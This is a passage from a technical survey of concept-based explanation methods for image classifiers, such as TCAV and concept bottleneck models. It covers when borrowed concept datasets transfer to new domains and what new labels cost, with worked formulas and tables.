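Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity w · δ / |w| equals |δ| times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. It is largest when w points along δ, so the best direction is the difference of the means.

Let δ be (1, 2, 0) in an outdoor dataset and (1, 0, 2) in an indoor one. The dog feature differs by the same amount in both, but the context differs by twice as much. For the outdoor direction w = (1, 2, 0), the steps are:

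```
Used outdoors:   w · δ = 1×1 + 2×2 + 0×0 = 5
                 |w| = √5
                 AUC = Φ(5 / (√2 × √5)) = Φ(1.58) = 94%

Used indoors:    w · δ = 1×1 + 2×0 + 0×2 = 1
                 AUC = Φ(1 / (√2 × √5)) = Φ(0.32) = 62%

Cosine between the two directions:  1 / (√5 × √5) = 0.2
```

By symmetry, the indoor direction has an AUC of 94% indoors and 62% outdoors. Both directions are named "dog" and perform very well on their own datasets, but they are almost at right angles. The table adds two other directions and a third setting, where dogs appear with neither grass nor sofas, so δ = (1, 0, 0).

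| Direction | AUC outdoors | AUC indoors | AUC in the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor (1, 2, 0) | 94% | 62% | 62% |
| Indoor (1, 0, 2) | 62% | 94% | 62% |
| Both datasets pooled (1, 1, 1) | 89% | 89% | 66% |
| Context removed (1, 0, 0) | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Removing the context features makes the two directions identical. It raises the AUC in the other dataset from 62% to 76% but lowers it in the original dataset from 94% to 76%. An analyst who chooses directions by their AUC on the original dataset would therefore reject the only one that works equally well everywhere. Assuming that images without dogs have the same means in both datasets, pooling helps in the two places that supplied the images but hardly at all in the third.

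Adding more randomly chosen outdoor photographs would make the estimate of δ more precise but leave δ itself at (1, 2, 0). Selecting photographs so that grass is as common without dogs as with them would help, but this requires labels for grass. Dense labels reduce the problem but do not remove it, because activations at the positions covering the dog still depend partly on the surrounding pixels.

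In a real network the features are neither independent nor equally variable, so a linear classifier also adjusts its weights to variation unrelated to the concept. This problem led Doumanoglou and colleagues to separate the writing direction from the reading direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) estimate the writing direction as the difference between the means. They tested this by inserting artificial concepts such as timestamps into images, so that they knew the true direction. The difference between the means was closer to it than the linear classifier's weights were, even though the classifier separated the images better. But their correction cannot remove the grass, because the grass is part of the difference between the means.

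Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, started from directions of this corrected kind and still found them mixed up with one another. In CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits, "beard" and "necktie" have similar directions because both are common in pictures of men. Adding the "necktie" direction to a face in an image generator could add a moustache as well. Erogullari and colleagues therefore learn all the directions together and add a penalty to the usual training objective:

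L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is a concept direction of length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between all pairs of directions, and the penalty is zero when they are all perpendicular. The weight α sets how strongly the penalty counts. In the reported tests on two networks, the directions became almost or completely perpendicular within 300 rounds of training, while the AUC stayed largely the same.

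In the dog example, a direction at a right angle to a clean "grass" direction would be exactly (1, 0, 0). But the penalty works only between labelled concepts, and a right angle is not always correct. A goatee is a kind of beard, so the two directions should overlap. Erogullari and colleagues let the analyst weight chosen pairs more heavily, but the analyst must still decide which overlaps are accidental.

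Directions that mix concepts lead to wrong explanations. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on artificial images of coloured shapes to recognise classes such as "striped triangles". In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for striped triangles, but the network classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, which would be very unlikely if its classification depended on red.

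That experiment changed the network's training data, so the network itself may have linked red with triangles. Rane and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied only the concept dataset. They trained a skin cancer classifier on images without any microscope artefact, then pasted an artificial microscope lens into between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images in the datasets used to explain it. The network could not have learned to rely on the lens because it had never seen it in training. The importance that a linear detector assigned to the lens still grew as the lens became more strongly correlated with melanoma, reaching up to 12% of the total over 18 concepts and classes, where an equal share would have been under 6%. Two kinds of concept activation vector also gave the lens high importance throughout.

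Rane and colleagues describe this as omitted-variable bias, the error in a regression that leaves out a relevant variable and credits its effect to another. Their method analyzes all the concepts and the class together, and it assigned the lens less than 1%. When two concepts overlap, it credits the shared part to whichever contributes more. They chose this convention to reduce false alarms, but it may sometimes credit the wrong concept. An independent check on the brain scans supports their explanation. A linear detector ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, presumably because older people are more often retired. But a statistical test that held age and seven other concepts constant found no significant link between employment status and the network's prediction.

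A concept direction depends as much on the images without the concept as on those with it. Nicolson and colleagues first used random skin images as negatives, then images that experts had marked as lacking the sign in question. With the second choice, "regular vascular structures" was most similar to its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". This may be because the two signs shared negatives. If each direction is a difference of means, with u and v the means for the two signs and n the mean of their shared negatives, the directions are u − n and v − n, and both contain −n. Even if u, v and n have equal length and are all at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5. The TCAV scores looked medically sensible, with irregular signs raising the "malignant" score, but Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical directions could be trusted.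 For the same reason, an analyst can't save work by taking the positives from an old dataset and the negatives from the target domain. The direction would then contain the whole difference between, for example, photographs and mammograms.

Because TCAV uses a layer's complete output, position in the frame can also act as context. The "dark borders" direction was strongest at the top of the image, even though a border can appear on any side. Flipping the concept images at random improved the detector's accuracy without any new labels.

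### The classifier never encoded the concept

A network trained to recognise skin cancer need not preserve information that doesn't help with that task. Rane and colleagues compared their clean network with one trained on data in which 40% of the melanoma images contained the microscope lens. Both networks encoded the lens in their early layers because it was visible in the input. The clean network had discarded it by the fourth layer before the output, while the other kept it to the end. Even good labels for the lens would therefore be of little use in the clean network's last layers.

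A concept detector can perform poorly for several reasons. *FastCAV* (2025) states the usual assumption, which is a reasonable first guess: if a linear boundary cannot separate the concept images in feature space, the network did not learn the concept adequately. In the melanoma study, the detectors for clinical signs were only 50–65% accurate with random negatives, where 50% is chance, although the classifier had an AUC of 0.91. A change of domain is an unlikely cause, because the concept images were close-ups of skin lesions like those the classifier had trained on. The network may diagnose melanoma without using the signs that dermatologists use. There may also have been too few images per sign (70), or no flat boundary may fit the way the network encodes the signs.

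If the network does not encode a concept, the weak detector is a correct result, and the analyst should leave the concept out of the explanation. A strong detector does not prove that the network uses the concept. The detector for employment status, for example, easily read the concept from a network that did not use it.

### What more labels can cure

| Cause | More labels from the old domain | What else is needed |
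|---|---|---|
| No word for the feature | No help | Experts who look at target-domain images, name the feature and label it |
| Different appearance | Help only if the old domain also contains the target's version | Target-domain examples of the concept |
| Different context | Help if the concept and its context vary independently; random additions do not | Target-domain images with and without the concept, where the old domain lacks suitable combinations |
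| Concept not encoded | No help | An earlier layer, or an explanation without the concept |

Existing images can teach a detector to tell dogs from grass, because photographs of dogs on carpets and of empty lawns are easy to find. For a mass in a mammogram, the analyst needs images from the target domain that show the surrounding tissue and the harmless structures a detector might misclassify as a mass.

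Labelled images from the target domain also help to identify why a concept detector fails there. If a detector trained on the old labels fails in the target domain but one trained on target-domain labels works, the network encodes the concept, and the first detector failed because the old images differ in appearance or context from those in the target domain. If both fail, the layer being tested probably doesn't encode the concept, provided the new labels are numerous and accurate enough.

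## Testing whether an existing concept dataset can be reused

Before paying for new labels, an analyst can test whether an existing concept dataset is good enough. Ramaswamy and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that the choice of dataset matters. They explained one classifier twice with the same methods, changing only the concept dataset.

### The dataset swap

The classifier was a ResNet18 trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The two concept datasets were parts of Broden, one with 19,733 images from ADE20k and the other with 10,103 from Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried three explanation methods with each dataset.

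The simplest method was a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's answer from the concepts people labelled in the image. A penalty keeps the number of concepts small, and those with the largest coefficients form the explanation. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

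The base rate, the share of images that contain a concept, is probably part of the reason. Dogs appear in 0.5% of the ADE20k images and 12.0% of the Pascal images. Since 60% of each dataset was used for training, the regression had about 59 images with dogs from ADE20k and 727 from Pascal. With only 59, the penalty could easily remove "dog" from an explanation, regardless of how the network uses dogs. The scenes also differ. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

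The second method, Network Dissection, named 123 units with both datasets. Some units received similar names, such as "plant" and "potted plant", but others received unrelated ones. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. The paper reports 60 units with very different names, but its supplement reports 69.

A unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could correctly get either name. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this by scoring each of the 69 units on the name from the other dataset, and only 7 passed the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04. This check probably misses many such units because the two datasets use different words. ADE20k has "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". Eighteen of the 69 units got one of these three vehicle names from Pascal, and all 18 score exactly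 zero for that name on ADE20k. This is probably because ADE20k lacks the word, since other units do detect its buses, planes and trains.

Rare concepts cause a similar problem. A unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels, so a concept that fills less than 0.02% of them cannot reach the cut-off, even if the mask covers all of it (0.0002/0.005 = 0.04). A unit that responds strongly to horses would therefore get another name in a dataset with almost no horses. The swap shows that a unit's name depends on the dataset, but not that either name is wrong.

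For the third method, TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned a direction from each dataset for each of 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images. The detectors worked well on the dataset they were learned from, with a mean AUC of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had low cosine similarity, ranging from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling", with a mean of 0.087. (The text of the paper gives the average as 0.078, which is the median of the 32 values in the supplement.) In a space of 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.044, and 18 of the 32 values lie within two standard deviations of zero.

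### What a low cosine does and does not show

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation is valid only for images from the same distribution as the concept dataset. They may well be right, but the low cosines are weaker evidence than they seem, because two directions can differ even when they come from the same dataset.

One reason is sampling noise. Suppose that a layer has d independent features with variance 1, and that δ is the true difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. An analyst estimates δ from n images with the concept and n without. Each coordinate of the estimate then has an error with variance 2/n, and the squared length of the whole error is about 2d/n. For two estimates from separate samples of the same dataset:

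```
cosine ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + 2d/n)

AUC ≈ Φ( |δ|² / √(2(|δ|² + 2d/n)) )
```

With d = 512 and |δ| = 3, this gives:

| Images with and without the concept | Cosine between two estimates | AUC of each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 + 50 | 0.31 | 88% |
| 100 + 100 | 0.47 | 93% |
| 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.90 | 98% |

So two detectors with an AUC of 88% can have a cosine of only 0.31 even if their datasets don't differ. The error term shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This is in line with *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, in which Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found, in theory and in experiments, that the variance of concept directions falls roughly as one over the number of random images.

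The cosines in the table are still well above 0.087, which suggests that the two datasets lead to different directions. But real features are correlated, which can make logistic regression directions much less stable. If two features rise and fall together, a detector can use either one, so the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have almost the same AUC but a cosine of zero.

The obvious control is to divide ADE20k at random into two halves, learn a direction from each, and compute their cosine. If it is around 0.8, the drop to 0.087 is due to the change of dataset, but if it is around 0.1, the change of dataset explains almost none of the drop. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports this comparison. They also don't report how well the ADE20k directions detect concepts in Pascal images, which is what an analyst most needs to know before reusing labels.

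The supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper contains a useful test that requires no concept labels. They reset the classifier's last layer and retrained it on the concept dataset's images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched 63.7% of the predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. For a bird classifier and the CUB test images, which resemble its training data, the figure was 89.3%. They treat these figures as upper bounds on how much of the model an explanation based on that dataset can capture. The comparison with ADE20k is somewhat unfair to Pascal, which has only half as many images from which to learn 365 classes.

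Chiaburu and colleagues found that Interpretable Basis Decomposition depended on the dataset in a similar way. With Broden's texture images, the method's explanations of the garter snake and the mud turtle had a similarity of 0 to the correct answer. With the tailored images described in the previous section, the similarity was above 0.99 for both.

Both experiments explained classifiers of everyday photographs. ADE20k and Pascal are about as similar as two independently collected concept datasets are likely to be, so swapping them does not measure the effect of moving from photographs to mammograms. The problem is probably worse for mammograms, but these experiments do not show how much worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that they tested each method in only one setting.

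### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

An explanation such as "this is a bathroom because it has a bathtub" assumes that the network can recognise bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by using the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet to train linear detectors for the concepts in Broden and CUB. They then compared the detectors with the class predictions of the networks to be explained.

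Their measure was normalised average precision. Average precision ranks the images by a detector's score. For each image that contains the concept, it takes the share of images down to that rank that contain the concept, then averages these shares. Rare concepts get lower values, so the normalised version computes precision as if every concept were equally common. The assumed base rate was 1 in 365 for Broden and 1 in 200 for CUB, to match the numbers of classes.

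| Dataset | Median for concepts | Median for classes | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 classes | 7.6% | 37.5% | 0.3% |
| CUB concepts, CUB classes | 2.3% | 65.9% | 0.5% |

A detector with a value of 7.6% can still be useful if its concept is rare. For a detector that finds 80% of the images with a concept and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 90% of the flagged images are correct if the concept occurs in one image in ten, but only 18% are if it occurs in one in 365. This is how the 32 detectors in the swap could have AUCs of around 90% while the typical Broden concept scores so low here. The 32 were also among the most common concepts.

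The gap also appears in individual explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues took ten random scene classes and looked up the five most important concepts for each according to Interpretable Basis Decomposition. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the class itself. All five concepts for "bathroom" scored below the class's 43.3%: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%. For "water park", four of the five concepts were easier to detect than the class or about as easy.

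This matters because a poor detector may respond to something other than the concept it is named after. If the "bathtub" direction mostly picks up tiles and white surfaces, it will fit the class "bathroom" well, and the explanation will attribute to bathtubs an effect that comes from the room as a whole. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore call learnability necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Koh and colleagues say the same about high concept accuracy.

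Their advice to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class is too strict. A network can recognise a class reliably by combining several signs that it detects less reliably. Suppose five independent signs each have an AUC of 76%, which corresponds to a difference of 1 between the means in the formula from the previous section. Together they give a difference of √5 and an AUC of 94%. Each sign is then harder to detect than the class, even though the class depends only on these signs. The rule would also remove all five concepts, including the toilet, from the explanation of "bathroom".

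The comparison is also uneven, because the class figures come from networks trained to predict those classes, while some concept detectors had little more than ten positive examples. Using features from a Places365 network did not change the Broden result significantly, so the choice of features is probably not the main reason for the difference, but a shortage of labels may be.

### Evidence that borrowed concepts can work

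Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, reported much more encouraging results. Their method turns an existing network into a concept bottleneck model without concept labels for the network's own images. For each concept, they learn a direction c, as in TCAV, from 50 pairs of images with and without it, which can come from another dataset. A new image with activations f(x) then gets the concept score

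f(x) · c / |c|²

and a sparse linear classifier learns to predict the class from these scores. Only this last step needs labelled images from the target domain, and the labels are for classes, not concepts.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used concepts from Broden to classify ordinary photographs. For skin lesions, they followed Lucieri and colleagues in taking eight clinical signs from Derm7pt, then applied them to two other collections, HAM10000 and ISIC.

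| Target images | Source of concepts | Measure | Original model | With borrowed concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Broden | Accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Broden | Accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% |
| COCO-Stuff | Broden | Average precision | 77.0% | 74.1% |
| HAM10000 | Derm7pt | AUC | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| ISIC | Derm7pt | AUC | 82.1% | 73.6% |

The HAM10000 result is impressive for only eight concepts. The weights also made medical sense. Blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks counted towards "malignant", while regular streaks and typical pigment networks counted towards "benign". Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that a model using the eight concepts also performs as well as the original model on ISIC, but their table shows a loss of 8.5 points.

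They also tested whether a user could correct a model by editing its concepts. In one of ten cases, the training images of tables all contained a dog and the test images did not. Setting the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table", and making the corresponding edit in the other nine cases, raised the average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Scaling up the remaining weights raised it to 75.0%. The improvement is indirect evidence that the borrowed "dog" direction is related to dogs, but the gain from removing the concept alone is only about one standard error.

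None of these figures measures how often the model recognised a concept correctly in a target image. Class accuracy is a poor substitute, as Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They replaced the concept directions with meaningless random ones. On CIFAR-100, models with concepts from Broden or other common sources were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

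This is because the last classifier can recover the original activations from enough scores of any kind. For example, if the activations are two numbers, a and b, and the "concepts" are a + b and a − b, half the sum of the scores is a and half their difference is b. Real layers have hundreds of features, but their activations usually vary along far fewer dimensions, so a moderate number of random directions can be enough.

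This objection is weaker against the skin models, since eight random directions would probably not capture much of a large layer. A more likely problem is that the directions for clinical signs detect melanoma rather than the signs themselves. Suppose 80 of 100 melanomas have a certain sign, as do 10 of 100 harmless moles. A detector that separates melanomas from moles perfectly, but does not otherwise respond to the sign, would still detect the sign with an AUC of 85%. Among the melanomas alone, its AUC would be 50%.

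### Tests that measure the concepts themselves

Schmalwasser and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the correct concepts, using artificial images of shapes that differ in form, colour and texture. They trained a network on images with several shapes. They then learned the concept directions from four different sets of images and checked those directions on target images with one shape each.

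| Concept images | Cosine with true direction | Concept accuracy on own images | Concept accuracy on target images | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target images | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several shapes, first set | 0.97 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several shapes, second set | 0.57 | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different, such as abstract patterns | 0.47 | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

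The last column uses the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes in place of the trained classifier. This rule cannot compensate for wrong concepts, and accuracy fell from 100% to 21% with the visually different images. An analyst who looked only at concept accuracy on the original images (98%) and class accuracy (100%) would not have noticed the problem.

For the first set with several shapes, the directions were almost perfect and the fixed rule gave the right class 99% of the time, yet the detectors judged only 70% of the concepts correctly. The likely cause is that the scores, though they rank the images well, are all too high or too low for the threshold. An analyst can correct this with a few labelled target images. Because AUC does not depend on the threshold, it is a better measure than accuracy for deciding whether to reuse a direction.

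Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a check that needs no concept labels in the target domain. One trains a classifier to tell the concept dataset from the target images by their activations. If it makes errors at a rate ε, the estimated distance between the two is

D = 2(1 − 2ε)

The distance D is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no errors. Under certain assumptions, including that a concept means the same thing in both sets, the concept detectors' error on the target images is at most their error on the original images plus D/2 and some smaller terms. Across the four sets of shapes, the correlation between D and the actual error was above 0.9.

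The bound is useless for distant domains. Almost any classifier can distinguish a street photograph from a mammogram, so D/2 is close to 1, and the detectors' error could be anything. The distance is more useful for ranking candidate datasets, although the evidence for this comes from one artificial domain.

Two other tests changed the background or style of real images, but they measured how accurately models predicted classes, not concepts. Koh and colleagues tested bird classifiers on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species has different backgrounds in training and testing. Concept bottleneck models made fewer errors than an ordinary network. Zeng and colleagues found no such advantage when the style changed. Besides using the bird paintings described earlier, they took models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on clip art, sculptures and 3D models.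 On all three, the model with human-written concepts lost slightly more accuracy than a plain linear classifier on the same CLIP features.

| Change of style | Loss with concepts | Loss without concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs to clip art | 13.8 points | 10.4 points |
| Animal photographs to sculptures | 26.2 points | 22.4 points |
| Vehicle photographs to 3D models | 31.6 points | 29.9 points |

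The two results are compatible because a concept such as wing colour looks the same against a different background, while a sculpture has no fur colour to detect.

### A test before reuse

The following procedure combines these checks, starting with the one that takes the least work. Steps 2 to 4 apply to each concept separately, so an analyst may keep only part of a dataset.

| Step | New labels needed | Result that rules out reuse |
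|---|---|---|
| 1. Vocabulary coverage | None | The dataset has no match for the signs that experts consider most important |
| 2. AUC on target images | Concept labels for a small reference set | The AUC cannot be told apart from 50%, overall or within the classes |
| 3. Split-half control | None | Directions from the two halves agree no better than random ones |
| 4. Agreement of explanations | None | The effect of the concept changes sign between the halves |

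For step 1, the analyst asks experts which visual signs they would look for in the target images and compares their list with the dataset. The example images matter as well as the names, because "autobus" and "bus" are the same concept, while "dotted" may mean different concepts for fabric and a cheetah. If more than one dataset covers the list, the distance D can help the analyst choose between them.

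Step 2 is the most important because only it measures whether the old labels work on the new images. Experts label the concepts in a reference set, a small set of target images kept for checking (the section on checking explanations covers its size). The analyst trains the detectors on the old dataset, using activations from the target classifier, and computes their AUC on the reference set. The analyst should then compute the AUC within each class, for example among melanomas only, to find detectors that recognise the class rather than the concept.

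The AUC has no accepted minimum. A detector with an AUC of 70% puts three in ten pairs of images in the wrong order. That seems too unreliable for explaining a single image but may be enough for comparing averages over hundreds of images.

For step 3, the analyst randomly splits both the images with the concept and those without it in the old dataset, then computes the cosine between the directions obtained from the two halves. A single split can be misleading, so averaging over several is better, much as Nicolson and colleagues average over training runs with different random images. Using only half the images for each direction lowers the cosine. In the simple noise model above, a cosine of r between halves corresponds to 2r/(1 + r) between two full datasets, so 0.31 becomes 0.47.

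If a second dataset has the same concept, the analyst can compare the directions learned from the two datasets, using as many images from each as there were in each half. A cosine of 0.5 between halves and 0.1 between datasets means that the choice of dataset affects the direction. A detector that passed step 2 may still be usable, since different directions can detect a concept equally well, but two good detectors can give different TCAV scores.

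Step 4 tests whether the explanation is stable by producing all of it once from each half of the dataset, and again from the second dataset if there is one. An explanation can change even when the concept directions are stable. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that concept directions vary less as the number of images grows, but TCAV scores may not. This can happen when a concept has almost no effect on a class. TCAV counts only the sign of the effect, so a tiny change in the direction can move the score from near 0 to near 1. If "irregular streaks" raises the "malignant" score with one half of the dataset and lowers it with the other, the analyst should leave that concept out of the explanation, however high its AUC.

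## Estimating what it costs to label a new domain

If a borrowed dataset fails these tests, the analyst has to pay for new labels. A few numbers are enough to roughly estimate the cost.

### A cost formula

```
cost = V + (N × t × R × w) / 3600 + A

N = n / p
```

V is the cost of choosing and defining the concepts, and A is the cost of settling disagreements between readers. The middle term is the cost of labelling N images, with R readers per image who each take t seconds and are paid w per hour. If a concept has a base rate of p, readers must look through about n / p images to find n that show it, and they will also see plenty that don't. When readers label all concepts in one pass, the rarest concept determines N.

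The formula for N applies to TCAV and other methods that train a separate detector for each concept. A concept bottleneck model of the kind Koh and colleagues built needs labels for all its training images, so N is the size of the training set. Partial labelling can reduce that number. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a multimodal model to label at most 1,000 images per concept, and trains each concept only on the images labelled for it.

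### How many examples a concept needs

De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) provide the most direct evidence on n in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*. They trained concept detectors on the activations of eight networks, seven of them convolutional. The networks classified everyday objects, clothes, scenes, birds, German traffic signs and computer-drawn trains. The detectors ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks, and each was trained on equal numbers of images with and without its concept.

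For concepts relevant to the network's task, such as a bird's yellow belly, detector accuracy rose quickly and levelled off at around 200 training images. With 250 images (125 with the concept and 125 without), accuracy averaged 97.3% of its highest measured value. The 250 include a quarter set aside for tuning, but not the 100 to 1,000 further images used to test each detector.

The 97.3% figure slightly overstates what a detector learns from 250 images, because guessing already gets half the answers right. If the highest accuracy is 90%, a detector with 250 images reaches 87.6%, which is 94% of the possible gain over guessing. The 97.3% is also an average, and none of the networks worked on medical or satellite images. An analyst could buy labels in batches and stop when accuracy levels off.

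Concepts irrelevant to the task, such as a traffic sign's pole, needed more images and still did worse, probably because the network retains little information about them. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues could compare relevant and irrelevant concepts only for the signs and trains, because they treated all concepts in the other datasets as relevant.

On the same two datasets, they found that larger networks did not need more labels. With the same labels, scaling the networks up raised detector accuracy by 1.8%, and scaling them down lowered it by 3.9%. They also found that taking some or all of the detectors' training images from the network's own training set had no significant effect on accuracy. An analyst can therefore label images that the classifier's developers already have, which often come with class labels, instead of collecting new ones. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that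 reusing these images could have effects that test accuracy does not show.

Learning a stable concept direction takes more labels than training an accurate detector. With 125 images that show the concept and 125 that don't, the noise model from the previous section gives a cosine similarity of 0.52 between directions learned from two separate samples. Raising it to 0.90 takes about eight times as many images. An analyst who plans to use TCAV should therefore treat 125 images of each kind as a minimum.

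### How long an image takes

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how quickly lay people recognise concepts. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at photographs of places, such as shops and homes, and marked each concept on a list as present or absent.

| Concepts on the list | Median time per image | Time per concept | Share of present concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
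| 8 | 17.4 s | 2.2 s | 71.7% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 1.7 s | 61.0% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 1.4 s | 56.8% |

These times are somewhat longer than labelling alone would take, because participants also had to guess which of four classes the classifier had predicted. Another group made only this guess, using example images instead of concepts, and took 11.6 seconds. The group with 32 concepts saw five photographs instead of ten because ten made the study too long and overwhelming, so longer sessions might lower recognition further.

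The times lie close to a straight line:

```
t ≈ 7.8 + 1.2 × (number of concepts)
```

For 16 concepts this gives 27.0 seconds, close to the measured 27.5. About 8 seconds per image do not depend on the list, so one pass with 32 concepts is faster than several passes with shorter lists. Four passes with 8 concepts each would take 70 seconds, but readers would probably recognise about 72% of the concepts instead of 57%.

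Recognition rates this low affect the estimate. If 125 images show a concept, a reader who recognises 56.8% of them finds 71 and labels the other 54 "absent". If three such readers make mistakes independently, a majority vote finds only 60% of the images, while accepting every image that at least one reader marks finds 92%. The 92% is optimistic, since all three readers are likely to overlook the same inconspicuous objects. Specialists reading familiar images may miss less, but they may also take longer.

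The advice to use no more than 32 concepts in an explanation comes from the same study. Participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing how often each matched the classifier. Of these participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Longer explanations also didn't help people predict the classifier's answer. Participants were right 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32, slightly above the 60.0% for the group that saw example images.

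Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test recognition with more than 32 concepts, so the limit is based mainly on what people preferred. It applies to a single explanation, and explanations of different classes can use different concepts from a larger vocabulary. Still, about 32 concepts is a reasonable size for a first dataset.

### Hourly rates

Ramaswamy and colleagues paid participants 12 dollars an hour and spent about 800 dollars in total. The participants viewed 1,000 images between them, so each viewing cost about 80 cents. At the median times, viewing the images would have taken only about 7 hours and cost 86 dollars. The rest presumably went on consent forms, instructions, practice, the questions about preferences and other expenses. A few participants working long sessions would therefore cost less per image than many working short ones.

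Expert rates vary widely. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) paid about 10 dollars an hour, less than its lay participants earned, to 15 people with professional experience in photography, AI-generated images and image quality. The total was about 15,000 dollars, or about 1,500 hours at that rate. A radiologist or dermatologist would probably charge much more. The example below assumes 100 dollars an hour, a round number rather than a documented rate.

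### Vocabulary and disagreements

Choosing the concepts takes little work where a field already has agreed terms. The clinical terms in *SkinCon* needed no detailed definitions, because dermatologists learn them in training. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues took their traffic-sign concepts from a United Nations convention that describes the shape, colours and symbol of every sign.

No such list of attributes existed for white blood cells. *WBCAtt* (2023) started with five attributes suggested by pathologists and worked with them to extend the list to 11. Biomedical students then labelled the images and took unclear cases back to the pathologists. Most of the work is therefore paid at a low hourly rate, but some expert time is still needed throughout the project.

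The agreement figures for *SkinCon* are high, but they may understate disagreement. One dermatologist labelled all the images. Another checked 323 of them and accepted 97.6% of the 1,082 labels, but saw only the concepts already marked and so could not identify any that the first had missed. Two more dermatologists labelled 956 images independently and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time.

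Even 94% agreement leaves many disagreements, because the first check implies that an image has on average only 3.35 of the 48 concepts. If the 94% covers all 48 yes-or-no judgements, two dermatologists disagree on 2.9 concepts per image. If each marks 3.35 concepts, they share about 1.9, so each confirms only 57% of the other's marks. An analyst should therefore ask for agreement on the concepts marked present, since agreement on absent concepts can hide poor agreement on present ones.

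Disagreement can also come from the concept itself. In *WBCAtt+* (2026), which adds pixel-level labels to the blood cell images, cell size had the lowest agreement score of the attributes, 79.21. Annotators judged size by comparison with nearby red blood cells, which left many borderline cases. Better instructions can help. *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (2026) compared three ways of organising crowd labelling and found that a method built on a hierarchy of visual properties gave the highest agreement for slightly more time and pay.

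### What wrong labels cost

Some wrong labels will remain, and the analyst can make up for random ones by buying more. Suppose that a share a of the "present" labels and a share b of the "absent" labels are wrong, for reasons unrelated to anything else in the image. The difference between the two groups' mean activations then shrinks from δ to (1 − a − b)δ but keeps its direction. In the noise model from the previous section, n images with such labels are worth about

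(1 − a − b)² × n

images with correct labels. With a = b = 0.2, each label is worth 0.36 of a correct one, so the analyst needs 2.8 times as many.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered detector accuracy by 9.3% in relative terms. Beyond 30%, accuracy fell quickly. They then checked real labels by relabelling samples of images for 11 of CUB's bird attributes. On average, 18.2% of the original labels were wrong, and training on them lowered accuracy by 13.1%. The two drops are only roughly comparable, because the 9.3% is an average over all the networks and the 13.1% comes from CUB alone.

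The loss is probably larger because CUB's errors are not random. The published counts add up to 1,808 errors among 5,361 "present" labels (34%) but only 149 among 5,549 "absent" labels (3%). Of 500 images labelled "white crown", 259 did not show one. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues counted an attribute only if it was visible in the image, whereas some of the original annotators may have marked what they expected the bird to have. A detector trained on such labels learns partly to recognise the species, and more labels of the same kind would not correct this.

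Giving readers a written rule to mark only what they can see costs almost nothing. Hiding the class from them may also help. The students who labelled the blood cells knew each cell's type, which may have made them faster but could also have influenced their answers.

When suitable images are plentiful, paying one reader per image is better value for training a detector than paying several. If each reader gets 20% of the labels wrong at random, a majority vote of three gets 10.4% wrong. By the formula above, 1,000 images with three readers each are then equivalent to 627 correctly labelled images, while 3,000 images with one reader each are equivalent to 1,080. Several readers are worth paying for in a reference set, because wrong labels there distort the measured AUC.

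### A worked example

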